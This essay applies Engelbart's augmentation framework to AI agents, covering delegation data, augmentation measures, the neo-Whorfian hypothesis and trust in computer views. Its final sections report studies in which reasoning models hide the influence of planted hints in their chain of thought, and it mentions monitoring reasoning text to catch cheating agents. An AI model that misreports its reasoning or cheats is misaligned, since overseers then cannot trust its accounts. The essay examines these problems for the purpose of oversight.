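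The same job can involve very different amounts of direction. In its Economic Index of June 2026, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) rated how much the AI decided for itself on a scale from one to five. Building a website leaves much more to decide than translating a document, but the product also made a difference. In the chat and office products, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single prompt from a person. Across all conversations, Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher for autonomy, and about two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task. A gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same AI model, so the users and the design of the product must account for part of it.

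### Routines that put the computer in charge

Engelbart let the computer direct some of the work. Joe, who likens his computer to a helper, lets it run some routines that neither of them understands as a whole. In some processes the computer takes charge, partly reversing the roles of person and machine.

A long tax form often directs both the clerk and the client who complete it, and they may be glad of the guidance. The form determines the next question, the client finds the figure needed to answer it, and neither person can explain why line 40 subtracts line 37.

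In such cases, people had settled the direction beforehand. Someone designed the tax form, just as users like Joe designed their own routines. A user who wondered why the computer had asked for something could in principle examine the routine and find the step responsible. An AI agent composes much of its routine during the work, in response to what it finds, and may never follow the same sequence again. The person may still be able to read a record of what the agent did, but has no previously agreed procedure to compare it with. A machine in the executive role therefore fits Engelbart's model quite well as long as it follows a stored plan, but is harder to fit when it makes the plan itself.

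### Augmentation, automation and symbiosis

Much later, in the IBM symposium talk *Improving Our Ability to Improve*, Engelbart (2003) distinguished augmentation from automation in a way that would exclude some of these arrangements. Computers calculating and printing telephone bills or tracking bank charges are examples of automation. Augmentation extends what people can do with their own minds and senses. A shovel and a bulldozer both augment digging, because neither digs by itself. The bulldozer augments it more, and also takes more training to use well.

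The contrast with Joe's helper is partly one of emphasis. A routine that briefly runs on its own during a person's work can still augment that person, just as a bulldozer's engine helps the driver without needing constant attention. With the telephone bills, nobody is trying to work anything out, so the computer has no larger piece of human thinking to support.

Engelbart also thought that automation suited routine work and augmentation suited tough problems, whose solutions came from "the insights and capabilities of people working together", with computers to help them. This was a reasonable description of computing in 2003, but agents have since weakened the connection. Research tasks that take two to four hours at an AI company are not routine, yet by OpenAI's count agents now complete almost half of them without help. We can no longer safely infer from the difficulty of a task that a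 person did it with a computer's help.

Today's researchers use the words "augment" and "automate" in a different sense. On the main page of its Economic Index, Anthropic explains that people augment their work when they collaborate with Claude and automate it when they delegate to Claude. This distinction describes the form of the exchange, whereas Engelbart was concerned with what happens to the person's ability. The form doesn't determine the effect on ability. Someone may go through 13 rounds on a blog post, ask for a livelier tone in 12 of them, and learn nothing about the subject. An experienced accountant may write one long prompt that sets out exactly how to reconcile two ledgers, and understand the result completely.

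Evidence from Claude Code suggests that such accountants are fairly common. Anthropic found that when the user seemed to be an expert in the task, each prompt set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Novices' sessions reached what the study calls verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. So the people who understood most also delegated most per instruction, which fits Engelbart's bulldozer. However, the result is partly built into the method. The AI model's expertise ratings took into account how precisely people gave directions and whether they corrected Claude, so people who direct well were likely to score as experts.

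There is other evidence that people stay involved where the work is most valuable. Anthropic matched conversations to occupations by task and found that users took 1.53 times as many turns in conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations as in those matched to the lowest-paid third. Claude also produced more output in each turn. Peter McCrory, a researcher at the company, gave a reason in January in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), saying that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks, so human direction is worth more there. If people direct agents because the agents struggle, that reason will weaken as the agents improve.

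Licklider's 1960 distinction between symbiosis and humanly extended machines concerns the person's role rather than the amount of exchange. Tong recounts that in the symbiosis Licklider hoped for, people would set goals, form hypotheses, determine criteria and evaluate results, while computers did the routine preparatory work. This can look like a humanly extended machine, in which people do only what is hard to automate. When 80% of delays come from agents waiting for a person, the person may be settling questions that need judgement, such as whether a cheaper supplier is worth the risk, in which case the agent is preparing for a human decision. Or the person may be clicking "approve" only because the software requires it, and has then become a component of the agent's process.

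Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, objects to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. Tong explains that Shneiderman treats them as separate scales and wants designers to aim high on both. A modern camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still decides what the picture looks like. The argument works well for cameras because the photographer can see the picture at once and take another. A buyer may not find out for six months that an agent chose a bad supplier, and by then the agent may have placed hundreds of orders for the same reasons. In such work, a person can keep high control over a highly automated system only if they can see the important decisions in time to change them.

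### Fulbright's thinking artifacts

Ron Fulbright, a computer scientist at the University of South Carolina Upstate, argues that the change is in the artifacts themselves. In *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation* (2022), he writes that past tools such as the abacus, Bush's memex and those from Engelbart's laboratory made it easier for people to think but did none of the thinking. In *Synthetic Expertise*, Fulbright and Walters (2022) conclude that the artifacts in Engelbart's framework "are about to change" because machines are becoming able to do high-level thinking and work with people as peers. They call such a machine a "cog", short for cognitive system.

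Fulbright and Walters describe the change in six levels. At Level 0 the human does all the cognitive work. Level 1 covers calculators and ordinary software. At Level 2, where they placed the recent advances of their day, machines recognize patterns and speech, but people make all the high-level decisions. Level 3 adds conversation, critique and the understanding of concepts, and Level 4 adds creative work without supervision. At Level 5 no human thinking remains. AI models now routinely hold conversations and criticize drafts, and an agent that completes a research task unaided has at least some of the independence of Level 4.

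Fulbright also proposes an "augmentation factor", the cognitive work done by the machine divided by the cognitive work done by the human:

A⁺ = W_C / W_H

The factor is zero for a person working without a machine, below one while the human does more of the work, and above one when the machine does more. The factor rises without limit as the human share shrinks. When the human does nothing, the denominator is zero and the factor is undefined, and Fulbright and Walters accept that it then makes no sense to speak of augmentation. Until that point, the formula treats a person as more augmented the less he or she contributes. Engelbart wanted the person to comprehend more, so he would probably not have considered this steady progress.

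The formula also measures the amount of thinking without regard to its place in the hierarchy. If hours are a rough stand-in for cognitive work (Fulbright instead defines it by how much the complexity of information changes), the factor at Anthropic in August was about six. It would be the same whether the employees spent their hours setting goals or correcting spelling. Fulbright calls his measures of this type "interesting conceptually but useless in a practical sense" because their quantities are so hard to measure.

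Fulbright therefore tried measuring results in a classroom experiment. He gave 46 students ten minutes to think of ways to stop broken clay targets from damaging the grass at a shooting range. A third received only the problem, a third also received five hints, and a third received ten. The hints were general ideas, such as using a disposable object or a phase change. He had decided in advance to prefer solutions that changed the target, because changing the field or the gun seemed too obvious. The students with hints were 74% better at producing solutions of that kind, and 27% better at producing only that kind.

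The experiment shows how suggestions can take over part of the direction without anyone noticing, though no machine took part, so it cannot show that artifacts have started to think. The experimenter decided which answers were good and picked hints to lead people there. The students did the composing and presumably felt that the ideas were their own, but the experimenter was the goal setter and policy maker. An AI model that offers a user five approaches to a problem may have a similar influence, even if the user makes the final choice.

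The claim that Engelbart's artifacts did no high-level thinking is fair for the equipment of 1962 but too strong as a description of what he expected. He wrote that future computers should give "direct and significant help" at many levels of the hierarchy, and he particularly wanted them to improve executive processes. Fulbright and Walters keep his framework, including its three kinds of process, and still call a person with a cog an "Engelbart-style system". They replace the tool with a peer but do not consider how this affects the methodology.

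### Whether an AI-run system is still an H-LAM/T system

The argument that a human still directs the work is that the parts are arranged as they were before. A human sets the goals and artifacts carry out processes, now at more levels, as Engelbart predicted. In the contractor model, the contractors don't have to be human. Directors of large companies have always depended on methods they couldn't carry out themselves, and nobody concludes that they have stopped directing. Engelbart also allowed that a person might only be responsible for a role and not play it, and the warehouse manager who reads a weekly summary is still responsible for what the agents order.

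Those who think the system has become a different kind of system can appeal to the definition, which requires the human to be trained in the methodology. If agents carry out most of the executive processes by methods the manager has never learned, most of the methodology in the warehouse does not meet this requirement. A second argument is based on the system's purpose. Engelbart assumes that the human will make the key decision in solving a complex problem, and that all the work before it prepares the human's mind to make it. If agents in the warehouse make the key decisions, the work no longer has that purpose.

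The second argument is better, but it proves less than it seems to, because it applies to each process separately. The manager may be well trained in setting stock levels and know nothing about how the agents negotiate prices. The warehouse is then an H-LAM/T system for setting stock levels but a hired service for negotiating prices. The comparison with a company director supports this, because a director's relation to the legal department is also closer to hiring than to using a tool. But the lawyers understand their own work, and together with their books and procedures they form H-LAM/T systems themselves. When agents negotiate the prices, there may be nobody at that level who understands how it is done.

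The choice of label affects what a company would do about a bad result. If the agents overpay and the warehouse counts as one H-LAM/T system, the company would improve the system's parts, with clearer displays, agreed terms and better training for the manager. If pricing is a service that the manager has hired, the company would act more like a builder's customer and seek a tighter contract, an independent inspection and the right to cancel.

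The right remedy depends mainly on whether the manager can still take a lower contract back. She does not have to negotiate prices every day. But if she could do it for a week, using the agents' records and changing their rules where she disagreed, then her methodology still covers the role and she has only delegated it. If she could only switch the agents off and wait for someone to repair them, she is responsible for a role she cannot perform.

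## Whether the means of writing symbols shape thought

Engelbart believed that the equipment people use to write, calculate and arrange symbols affects how they think as well as how fast they work. He called this the neo-Whorfian hypothesis. Similarly, a purchasing manager who takes price negotiations back from her agents may find that years of working through them have changed how she thinks about prices. Engelbart gave the hypothesis only a few pages, but it is his main reason for expecting computers to bring new ways of thinking.

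### Four stages of handling concepts and symbols

Engelbart divides the development of human intellectual capability into four stages. In the first, people could form concepts and think with them, but had no words or other symbols. His example is a person who lets a door swing shut and suddenly pictures someone following with hot coffee and sticky pastries. The person stops and thrusts an arm back toward the door without putting this into words. He thinks people could build primitive shelters, hunt, make war and play practical jokes with this ability alone.

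In the second stage, people learned to handle symbols in their heads. A shepherd with 27 sheep can remember one number and count the flock now and then. Without numbers, he would have to remember what each sheep looked like and check for each one.

In the third stage, people began to handle symbols by hand outside the head, with a stick in the sand or with pencil, paper and eraser. This supplemented their memory and ability to visualize. In the fourth, a computer displays symbols and arranges, stores, recalls and transforms them by very complex rules, responding rapidly to brief instructions. Engelbart expected this stage to involve concepts that nobody had yet imagined. He pointed out that people who had never drawn a symbol could not have predicted the bar graph, long division or the card file.

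The later stages add to the earlier ones, and Engelbart says that people are still biologically in the first. He offers the sequence as background, without archaeological evidence. Like the computer in Engelbart's fourth stage, an AI agent that delivers a finished market analysis does a great deal in response to brief instructions. But Engelbart's computer displays the symbols for the person to think with, whereas the agent's user may see only the conclusion.

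### The Whorfian and neo-Whorfian hypotheses

The original hypothesis is named after the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. Engelbart states it as the claim that a culture's world view is "limited by the structure of the language which that culture uses". In his explanation, people find it hard to express concepts their language has no words for, and so are less likely to learn much about them. Researchers now usually discuss such claims as linguistic relativity.

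Engelbart's own hypothesis adds the influence of tools. It holds that the means by which individuals control symbols outside the head directly affect both a culture's language and its capability for effective intellectual activity as these evolve. On this view, tools can change thinking directly or by changing language first. As an example of the direct effect, someone with plenty of cheap paper might get used to sketching several plans before choosing one. As an example of the indirect effect, office workers who use spreadsheets might start to talk about "scenarios" and come to see next year's budget as a choice between them.

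Only the indirect path requires Whorf to be right, so evidence against Whorf would not rule out the direct path. Engelbart's claim is also milder than Whorf's, because it asserts an effect rather than a limit. That makes his hypothesis easier to defend but harder to refute, since almost any effect would confirm it.

Engelbart considers the objection that a language will adapt if people often need a concept that is hard to express. He replies that language seems to be a self-organizing system, whose present state strongly affects what it can become next. He argues that, apart from new words and new uses for old ones, English has changed far less since Shakespeare than daily life has, and infers that it probably doesn't serve the mind as well as it could. But the same facts suggest that the structure of English has not limited people very much, since they could absorb railways, vaccination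 and income tax with a few new words.

### A pencil tied to a brick

To explore what his hypothesis implied, Engelbart considered imagining a better way to handle symbols, but found it simpler to make an existing one worse. He reasoned that brains like ours could have evolved in a world where the neatest possible writing tool was as unwieldy as a brick. So he and his colleagues fastened a pencil to a brick, wrote "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization," and compared the results with typing and ordinary handwriting.

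| Method | Time | Relative to ordinary handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds | 0.35 times as long |
| Ordinary handwriting | 20 seconds | – |
| Brick pencil | 65 seconds | 3.25 times as long |
| Brick pencil, large letters | 42 seconds | 2.1 times as long |

The brick made the writing slower and less precise. The writer could recover some speed by making the letters larger, but then needed a separate sheet to finish the sentence. Writing the passage twice tired the hand and arm.

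Engelbart then imagines a civilization with no better pencil. Its commerce and government would keep records in a very different form, so its social structure would have developed differently. The effort of calculating and writing out long arguments would discourage people from experimenting with sophisticated concepts. The culture would develop different concepts and probably symbols that took less movement to write. He concludes that this gives "a little intuitive substantiation" to the hypothesis.

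Engelbart's brick experiment shows that a clumsy tool makes writing slower, larger and more tiring, at least for someone copying one sentence with an untrained hand. A person who had used a brick since childhood would presumably do better. Engelbart only imagined the different records, institutions and concepts.

His own figures also suggest a test that he does not pursue. The typewriter was nearly three times as fast as the pen, which is almost as large a gap as the one between the pen and the brick. If slowing writers down threefold would have given a civilization different concepts, speeding them up by nearly as much should have left some mark on people who type. It may have done, but the effect is not obvious. (Typewriters are also bad at diagrams and equations, so speed is not the only difference.)

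Engelbart returned to the brick in a later talk, where he called it "happenstance" that the scale of our bodies and tools lets us write as fast as we do. Roach argues in *Writing Bricks* that Engelbart mainly wanted to get people thinking beyond familiar designs, not to claim that technology determines how a society develops. The brick serves that purpose well because trying it makes people notice how easy an ordinary pencil is to use.

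### The pocket look-up device

In his second thought experiment, Engelbart imagines a pocket dictionary device, which improves a tool instead of spoiling one. He asks how it would affect vocabulary, schooling and people's habit of exploring fields other than their own, and how organizations would work if everyone could quickly look up the rules that applied. He leaves these questions open.

Phones now do what he described, but they have changed so much else that isolating the effect of quick definitions would be very hard. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Writers might use rarer words because readers can look them up, but readers might learn fewer of those words if they can always look them up again.

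### The argument step by step

Put in order, the case for the hypothesis runs as follows:

1. People do much of their thinking with symbols, and do part of that work outside the head.
2. The means they use determine how much time and effort each operation takes.
3. People use easy operations more than laborious ones, so the means affect which methods they adopt and which ideas they develop.
4. Over generations, these habits change the culture's language and concepts.
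5. The language, in turn, affects how people think.

If all five are true, computers should eventually change both language and thought, because they make so many operations easier.

Few would dispute that work outside the head matters. In slides for a discussion of Engelbart's report, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2015) asks for the product of 427 and 784. This is hard to do in the head but easy with pencil and paper, which he finds strange, since all that has been added is some wood pulp and graphite. The brick also shows, in a small way, that tools change how much effort a task takes. The other steps are more open to dispute. Researchers have studied the influence of language on thought most directly with number words.

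### Number words

Tsimane', a language of the Bolivian Amazon, has a base-ten number system that can express quantities beyond 40, but not all of its speakers count that far. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language with exactly twenty number words*, Pitt and colleagues compared people who knew about 20 number words with people who could count to 40 or more. Both groups matched quantities fairly well in simple tasks. In harder tasks, the people with fewer number words seemed to switch from exact matching to estimating once the quantity exceeded their highest count. A shepherd who could count only to 20 might likewise have to estimate a flock of 27 sheep.

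These people all spoke the same language but differed in how much of its counting system they had learned, so the result fits Engelbart's idea of training in a language better than Whorf's claim about the language of a culture. The result is also consistent with the reverse explanation, that people who deal with large quantities learn more number words because they need them.

*Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition in an indigenous Amazonian group* summarizes mixed results from comparisons between languages. The Pirahã of the Amazon, whose language has no exact number words, succeeded at several exact-number tasks but had trouble when the sets were larger or they had to rely on memory. In Australia's Northern Territory, children who spoke Warlpiri or Anindilyakwa, which lack words for high exact numbers, did as well on tests as English-speaking children from Melbourne. The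 Melbourne children mostly used language to solve the tasks, while the Northern Territory children used spatial strategies.

Together, these studies count against the idea that people cannot think about exact quantities without words for them. They suggest that number words are a useful tool, especially for large sets and for remembering, but that people can sometimes use a different tool instead. The studies support a mild version of the claim that language affects thought, but they provide no evidence about whether writing equipment changes language.

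### Oranges, doughnuts and coffee cups

Experiments on the direct path have compared problems that are logically the same but take different physical forms. In *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (1994), Zhang and Norman used versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves objects of different sizes between three places. The solver may move only one object at a time, and it must be the largest object both in the place it leaves and in the place it enters. The puzzle has 27 possible positions, and the shortest solution in the experiment took seven moves.

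In their second experiment, 18 students each solved three versions in random order. In the version with oranges on plates, they had to memorize all three rules. In the version with rings on poles, described as doughnuts, a ring physically blocked the ones beneath it, so the students had to memorize only two rules. In the version with full cups of coffee, a cup with another on top of it could not move, and a small cup placed on a larger one would spill the coffee, so they had to memorize only one.

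The students solved the coffee version faster than the oranges version, with fewer moves and fewer errors. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01 for time, p < 0.02 for moves and p < 0.001 for errors). The doughnut version fell in between, but did not differ significantly from the coffee version. Every error broke a rule that the student had to memorize rather than one built into the objects.

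The form of the puzzle may also have affected how the students approached it. A good strategy is to move the smallest object to its destination first, which reduces the problem to two objects. Students did this in 16 of the 18 coffee games, compared with 11 of the orange games and 10 of the doughnut games. Zhang and Norman suggest that the cups helped the students discover the strategy, because a small cup could not go on top of a larger one. The numbers are small, but this result is the closest the experiment comes to showing that an external form can change how people think, as well as how fast.

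Moving information out of the head doesn't always help. In another experiment, with 36 students, some versions of the problem showed the ranking of the objects by size, while others used colours whose order the students had to memorize. Zhang and Norman expected size to work better, but the difference was not significant, perhaps because the order of three colours is easy to remember. Students solved the problem faster when position showed the ranking than they did with either size or colour.

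Both experiments lasted a few short games and measured how people performed with the objects in front of them. They support the claim that external forms affect methods, but they do not show whether the students thought differently the next day, let alone whether such forms change a culture over centuries.

### Roman and Arabic numerals

Numerals are a more realistic case, because whole societies have used different systems for centuries. Zhang and Norman consider it obvious that 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII. Multiplying symbol by symbol takes four small products in Arabic numerals but 30 in Roman numerals, because each of the six symbols in LXXIII has to be multiplied by each of the five in XXVII.

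But many of the 30 are very easy (X times X is always C), and addition can be simpler in Roman numerals than in Arabic. To add XXIII and XII, one collects the symbols and replaces five I's with a V to get XXXV, without memorizing any sums. *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices* (Schlimm and Neth, 2008) models the steps of addition and multiplication in both systems. It concludes that the two are computationally similar, with complex trade-offs between the notation and the procedure, and acknowledges that many people dispute this.

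If they are right, we cannot judge a notation apart from the method people use with it. This fits Engelbart's view that language and methodology are parts of one system. It also weakens a favourite example of his hypothesis, since people who calculated in Roman numerals may have been less handicapped than modern readers assume.

The evidence is thinnest for the claim that tools change a whole culture's language and concepts. Tools have clearly changed the shape of symbols. Scribes in ancient Mesopotamia first drew pictures in clay, but pressing a stylus into it was easier, and their signs turned into groups of wedges. Engelbart expected a civilization with brick pencils to save effort in a similar way. The change in the signs doesn't show that the scribes' ideas changed too.

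### Whether a better notation only saves time

A critic could accept all these findings and still say that a better notation only lets people do the same thinking faster and with fewer mistakes. The orange and coffee-cup versions of the puzzle have the same solutions, and a patient person can write the same text with a pencil tied to a brick as with an ordinary pencil. On this view, Engelbart mistook a change in the speed of thought for a change in its content.

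The best reply is that time and patience run out. Suppose someone will spend an hour on a calculation and needs 20 seconds for each line with a pencil or 65 seconds with a brick. They can write 180 lines with the pencil but only 55 with the brick, so they would abandon a 100-line calculation if they had only the brick. Over many years, a community that always gives up after 55 lines will miss whatever it could have learned from longer calculations.

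External aids also change the steps of a task. *Distributed Cognition* (2000) argues that the material world not only provides additional memory but also lets people reorganize a task around different internal and external processes. Someone who multiplies on paper, for example, works through single digits and keeps columns straight instead of holding large numbers in their head. Edwin Hutchins, who studies how people think with tools, denies that such tools directly amplify people's abilities. He writes that the skills people use with them tend to become highly developed, while the skills the tools displace may atrophy.

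The reply works for practical thinking, but it does not show that any thought is impossible without the right tool. The hour in the example is not a fixed limit, because a mathematician who cared enough would keep going with the brick. Nielsen objects that Engelbart neglects emotional involvement, since a deeply committed person with bad tools is often much more effective than an uncommitted one with great tools.

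The objection does not refute Engelbart's hypothesis, which is about "effective intellectual activity", because people who can finish longer calculations are more effective. To support his expectation of concepts "that we have never yet imagined", someone would have to show that a new tool led people to concepts they would not otherwise have reached, and neither the brick nor the puzzles show this.

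### How much of the model depends on the hypothesis

The evidence supports a weak form of the hypothesis, in which the means of handling symbols affect how well people work while using them, which strategies they find and which skills they practise. Most of the H-LAM/T model depends on no more than this weak form. Its division into human, language, artifacts, methodology and training does not depend on the hypothesis at all, and neither does its capability hierarchy or its separation of executive processes from the work they direct.

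The weak form also supports Engelbart's advice to design tools and methods together. Nielsen points out that even a tiny change in a basic capability may spread up through the hierarchy and greatly improve the results. His example, which requires no theory about language, is Scrivener, a program for writers that keeps research notes separate from draft text. A careful writer could do this by hand, but the program makes the habit hard to avoid.

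The weak form gives much less support to the step from the third stage to the fourth. Engelbart could no longer assume that giving people computers would lead to new language and new ways of thinking. Someone would have to design better concepts and train people to use them, and might fail. Any gains might also last only as long as people have the tool. A manager could negotiate very well while looking at a display of suppliers' prices but, if the display broke down, think about prices much as she did before she had it.

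## What counts as comprehension in the model

Engelbart locates understanding in a person's mental structure, and he treats concepts, symbols, procedures and equipment as means of building that structure. So a manager who negotiates well only while her display is working has gained a tool but little understanding.

### Five kinds of structuring

Engelbart uses "structuring" to mean organizing parts to produce synergism, so that they achieve more together than separately. He distinguishes five kinds of structuring but is not sure how many he will eventually need.

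| Kind | What it organizes | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Whatever in the mind provides understanding and a basis for action | Human (H) |
| Concept | Ideas, including new ones composed of older ones | Language (L) |
| Symbol | Words, lists, charts and tables that represent the ideas | Language (L) |
| Process | Steps of thought and action | Methodology (M), "plus a little more" |
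| Physical | The equipment itself | Artifacts (A) |

All five structures are present when a buyer compares suppliers. Her computer is a physical structure, and the routine she follows to collect quotes is a process structure. The table of quotes is a symbol structure that represents a concept structure, in which "total cost" combines price, delivery and breakages. Her mental structure makes her suspicious of a quote that looks too low.

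Engelbart does not explain the "little more" that process structuring includes. It probably covers processes inside the tool, since he elsewhere lists human, artifact and composite processes under the same heading. An AI agent's procedures would then be part of the system's process structure even if they are not part of the human's methodology. He does not treat training as a separate kind of structure. He describes learning as a change in what the brain has organized, so training presumably affects the mental structure and the processes a person can carry out. The kinds of structure also depend on one another in a loop, which is why he expects improvements to build up.

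Engelbart defines mental structure loosely, as the organization of images, associations, concepts "or whatever it is" that gives a person understanding, judgement and intuition. He assumes it serves as the person's working model of the world, but admits he does not know how it develops. It might grow like a garden, where someone plants seeds and pulls weeds but otherwise has to wait. It might come together like a basketball team, through long practice, or like a machine, which works as soon as someone assembles it correctly.

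If understanding resembles a machine, a designer might provide it in an afternoon with a good enough diagram, but if it resembles a basketball team, people will need practice that no diagram can replace. Engelbart leaves the question open and proposes to proceed by trial, giving people certain experiences and observing whether they then behave as if they comprehend. He cannot directly measure a mental structure and can only infer it from what people do.

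### From a concept to a mental structure

Concepts are the "medium of exchange" through which one person can help build another's mental structure. Engelbart thinks of a concept as a tool for the mind and of a symbol as its handle. He assumes that for any piece of understanding, someone could lay out a concept structure that another person "maps" into a mental structure. Some concept structures are easier to map or lead to better understanding than others, and a basic hypothesis of his study is that people can design better ones.

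Joe, the user in the invented demonstration, shows how this might work with an argument. He points out that an argument is usually a network, in which some statements depend on several others and some on none. His example consists only of the letters A to F, but a purchasing decision could have the same structure:

- A: The present supplier has delivered late for three months.
- B: Its next delivery will probably be late too (depends on A).
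- C: Another supplier charges 4% more but delivers on time.
- D: Sales double in the holiday week.
- E: Running out would cost more than the extra 4% (depends on B, C and D).
- F: The company should switch suppliers before the holiday (depends on A, D and E).

The statements and the links between them form the concept structure. The usual way to represent it in symbols is a paragraph of six sentences, which preserves the statements but obscures most of the links. Joe has the computer record each link and draw the argument as dots joined by lines, with every statement below the ones it depends on. When he points to a dot, its statement appears on a second screen. A reader looking at E can ask "How come?" and call up only B, C and D, or ask "So what?" and call up F.

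The final step takes place in the reader. Suppose the manager hears that the other supplier now charges 15% more. If she has mapped the network into a mental structure, she realizes that E and F need another look but B does not. If she has only memorized the six statements, she can recite F but may not notice that the news undermines it. The display is the same in both cases, so the difference in comprehension is in the reader.

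### The premise about the key decision

Engelbart assumes that a human makes the key decision in solving a complex problem. His central premise is that this decision arises from the state the person's mental structure has reached by then, and that the system's earlier work on the problem serves basically to bring the mental structure to that state. He writes that building a mental structure "puts the human up where he can see what is going on" and can point out the direction to move next.

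Few people would dispute that a deliberate decision comes from whatever is in the decider's mind. The claim about purpose is stronger, because it implies that every draft, calculation and display is preparation for one person's judgement. Engelbart weakened it slightly in 1963, when he wrote that such preparation was the purpose of "most of the system's activity". The change is sensible, because some necessary work, such as filing old drafts, doesn't improve anyone's judgement.

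The premise implies a criterion that Engelbart never states. If comprehension lies in the person's mental structure, and an answer can go from the computer to the outside world without changing that structure, then a system can always produce right answers without augmenting anyone's comprehension. Testing whether it augments comprehension therefore requires looking for a change in the person as well as checking the answers.

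This is an inference from the text, and other passages limit it. Engelbart also counts faster and better solutions as augmentation, so a system that only gives good answers would still augment the person in that respect. And the comprehension he asks for only has to suit the person's needs. Someone who presses the square-root key on a calculator needs to know what a square root is and roughly how large the answer should be, but not how the chip finds it. Someone responsible for a whole warehouse needs to understand much more.

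### The internal image and the views of it

Engelbart expected computers to hold material that people could not read directly. Someone who opens a notebook sees the symbols as the writer left them, but the symbols inside a computer can be quite unlike those on its screen. He writes that these internal symbols "need be none of our concern" as long as the computer can show the information in a form that matches how we think of it.

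Engelbart calls the stored version the internal image. It can have many dimensions and record relationships that the user never sees, so it could represent a complicated set of ideas far more accurately than anything a person would have the patience to draw. But it may also be "nearly incomprehensible to the direct inspection of a human (except in minute chunks)".

People therefore work with views of the image. The person specifies what he needs to know at that moment. The computer selects and rearranges the relevant material without changing the original, then applies "standard translation rules" to turn it into symbols he can read quickly and accurately. A simple view might bring together every statement that bears on one consideration, or replace technical terms with the reader's own definitions. If the person changes a view, the computer updates the image to match, and can detect some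 inconsistencies in his ideas as it does so.

The architect in the report's opening example works this way. The computer may store the building as thousands of coordinates, in which nobody could spot a badly placed door, but the mistake is obvious once the computer draws the view from the hallway. The 1963 chapter keeps the internal image but omits both the sentence about translation rules and the remark that the image may be incomprehensible, so readers who know only that version have missed the passage most relevant to AI.

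### Why people could trust those views

The arrangement depends on each view being faithful to the image, an assumption Engelbart does not discuss. He had good reasons to take it for granted. People wrote the translation rules, the rules stayed the same from day to day, and a programmer could read them. Much of the content came from the user, who would notice if a wall were missing from the drawing of his building. Programs had errors, but an error in a fixed rule tends to produce the same wrong picture each time, so someone can find and fix it.

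A faithful view can still mislead by what it leaves out. An average delivery time of three days may be accurate but hide one delivery that took twenty. Faithfulness is only a minimum requirement, but without it, a view can make readers confident that they understand something that does not exist.

The conditions that made it reasonable to trust a display in 1962 do not hold for an AI model's internal state. That state consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, whose meaning developed during training. Nobody entered the content by hand or wrote rules for translating it into English.

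The manager of an AI-run warehouse can still see accurately what the agents did, because an ordinary database produces her lists of orders, prices and delivery dates by fixed rules, but she has no equally dependable view of their reasons.

### What AI models write about their own reasoning

The easiest way to find out why an AI model gave an answer is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a chain of thought as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning. If the prompt's influence bypasses that reasoning, the text may look plausible and fit the answer, but it does not represent the computation that produced the answer.

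Researchers test for such shortcuts by planting them. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, and added six kinds of hint, including a suggested answer from the user. The hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs, and Young checked how often the model acknowledged the hint's influence. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. Overall, it was 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with the user and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. Young cites an earlier study that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

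These percentages are less exact than they look. When Young compared three ways of classifying the same cases, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. In a cruder keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained acknowledgements but only 28.6% of the final answers did, so a user who skips the reasoning would miss most of them. A model that mentions a planted hint may still leave out other influences that no experimenter was looking for.

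Even someone who reads a model's whole chain of thought may be unable to tell which parts mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, had it finish the problem 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. If the share jumps after a step, that step was important. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about checking for a mistake. The one about the problem's set-up had no effect, but the one about a point's coordinates led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to about 94%.

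Du and colleagues then had other AI models pick out the important steps from the text alone. The best one beat chance, but scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained specially for the task reached roughly half of that maximum when the answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right. These experiments used small models and mathematics problems, and people might judge the steps better than AI models did. The measure also doesn't count a logically necessary step as important if the reasoning model was certain to take it anyway. Still, if the pattern holds more widely, supervisors will find it hardest to see what made the reasoning work when it led to a right answer.

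An unfaithful account can still be useful. Young describes an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning may help reveal dangerous behaviour even if it does not mirror the computation. To catch cheating agents, a supervisor needs only text that tends to look different when they cheat. This is a reasonable standard for detection, but comprehension requires more, because a supervisor can notice the difference without knowing what caused it.

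People also give unreliable accounts of their own thinking. Engelbart writes that unconscious processes prompt much of everyday activity, and that most of us can "construct satisfying rationales for any action that may be challenged". A human assistant's explanation is not a view in his sense, because no fixed rule connects it with what went on in the assistant's head. The same is true of a language model's chain of thought, even when it looks like a direct record of the model's reasoning.

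### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a model between input and output, without relying on the model's own account. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin", which it could have memorized or reached by working out the state first. The researchers built a more readable replacement model with 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognizable ideas, and traced which features led to the answer. The result suggested that the model went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, although it also used a shortcut.

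Lindsey and colleagues then tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the model's own explanation, because the experiment could have failed. But they obtained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those successes captured a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A manager whose agents carry out 100 tasks a day could not commission such a study for each one.

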